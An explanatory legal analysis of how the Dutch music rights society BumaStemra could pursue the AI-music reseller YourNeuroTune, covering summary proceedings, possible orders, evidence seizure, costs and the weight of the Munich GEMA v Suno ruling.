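According to the Borgo Antico judgment, songwriters transfer their public performance rights to Buma, which enforces them in its own name. Buma therefore wouldn't need any songwriter to join the case. If a gym plays a song by a Buma member, Buma almost certainly has the right to sue.

The training claim is less straightforward. In its contract for music publishers, BumaStemra (2023) groups the rights it manages into bundles, and the one for background music covers playing radio and television broadcasts and sound carriers in public. Copying songs to train a model is a different use, so BumaStemra would have to show that its members had transferred the right to act against it, probably through Stemra. YourNeuroTune would probably ask for the contracts, since GEMA needed supplementary agreements on AI.

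BumaStemra could instead bring a collective action, in which an organisation sues on behalf of a group. BREIN works this way. Its *Dagvaarding* (2026), for example, summoned a defendant to appear before the court in The Hague on 29 July 2026. The claimant must first make a genuine attempt to negotiate. By law, waiting two weeks after inviting the other side to talk is always enough, but BumaStemra gave YourNeuroTune one day and, as far as anyone knows, no invitation. In full proceedings, a collective action must also go into a public register, so it would soon become known.

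BumaStemra seems to want a quick result, and summary proceedings could give it one within weeks. BumaStemra would have to show an urgent interest, and a continuing infringement normally counts as one. The judge provisionally estimates who would win, weighs the parties' interests and generally hears no witnesses or independent experts. A judge can also refuse to decide a case that is too complicated for this procedure. The procedure would work well for the claim about misleading advertising or for a track that obviously copies a hit. It would be poorly suited to deciding whether American fair use law covers Suno's training, and whether a Dutch reseller is then liable.

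Such a victory could be overturned on appeal, as BumaStemra's win against the file-sharing company Kazaa was. In November 2001, an Amsterdam judge gave Kazaa 14 days to stop its program from being used to infringe copyright in the Buma/Stemra repertoire, on pain of 100,000 guilders (about €45,000) a day. An appeal court overturned the order four months later, and in 2003 the Supreme Court left that decision in place. The 2001 judge had also ordered Buma/Stemra to resume licence negotiations with Kazaa within two days. YourNeuroTune might ask for a similar order, though Kazaa had already been negotiating and YourNeuroTune apparently has not.

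Even an order that survives is temporary. In an intellectual property case, the winner must normally start full proceedings within a period the judge sets, or the order can lapse. Full proceedings can easily take more than a year, but they allow expert evidence and a final decision on damages.

### What a judge could order

The orders against Borgo Antico show the usual pattern. Each society got a ban, with a penalty of €500 for every day the restaurant broke it, up to €25,000. Buma's ban covered only music from its own repertoire. A similar ban would let YourNeuroTune keep selling every track that contains no member's song, and the two sides would probably soon return to court over which tracks those were. To get a ban on all music from Suno, which is closer to what it demanded, BumaStemra would have to win its argument about training.

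BumaStemra might first want to secure evidence. In copyright cases, a Dutch judge can let a bailiff copy the other side's files without warning if the claimant shows that an infringement is sufficiently plausible. The bailiff would keep the copies until a judge gave BumaStemra access to them. YourNeuroTune's download records would be much better evidence than origin detection, because they would show which tracks came from Suno and whether those tracks predate v6.

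BumaStemra could also ask for a list of tracks and customers, the removal of infringing files, and damages or YourNeuroTune's profits. BREIN's summons over the television subscriptions similarly asks for a ban, disclosure of how many subscriptions the man sold, and full legal costs. The loser of a Dutch copyright case may have to pay all of the winner's reasonable costs, whereas in most other civil cases the loser pays a standard amount that covers only a fraction of them. For a start-up, these costs could exceed the damages. BumaStemra risks having to pay YourNeuroTune's costs if it leads with a copyright claim and cannot produce a copied song.

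### How much the Munich ruling would count

The Munich judgment would not bind YourNeuroTune even if it were final. EU rules require Dutch courts to recognise German judgments only between the parties to the case, which were GEMA and Suno. A Dutch judge may still treat the ruling as evidence and adopt its reasoning where it seems sound.

German and Dutch law on copying and on text and data mining both implement EU directives, so the Munich judges' views on whether a model contains copies are directly relevant to a Dutch court. Their interpretation of American law has less authority, because it was foreign law to them too. Their finding that two retired models had memorised six famous songs could help BumaStemra with tracks that resemble those songs, but it is very weak evidence about a quiet piano piece made with v6.

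An appeal court may also reach a different conclusion from the Munich court, and a cautious Dutch judge could wait for the appeal or refer questions to the EU Court of Justice. Judges in summary proceedings rarely do either, because these proceedings are meant to produce a quick decision. They would be more likely to cite the Munich ruling in support of a decision that also rests on Dutch grounds.

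The Munich court did not have to decide whether Suno's customers must pay creators too. Boles points out that a reseller can argue it took no part in the training, and the German judgment contains no answer to that argument.
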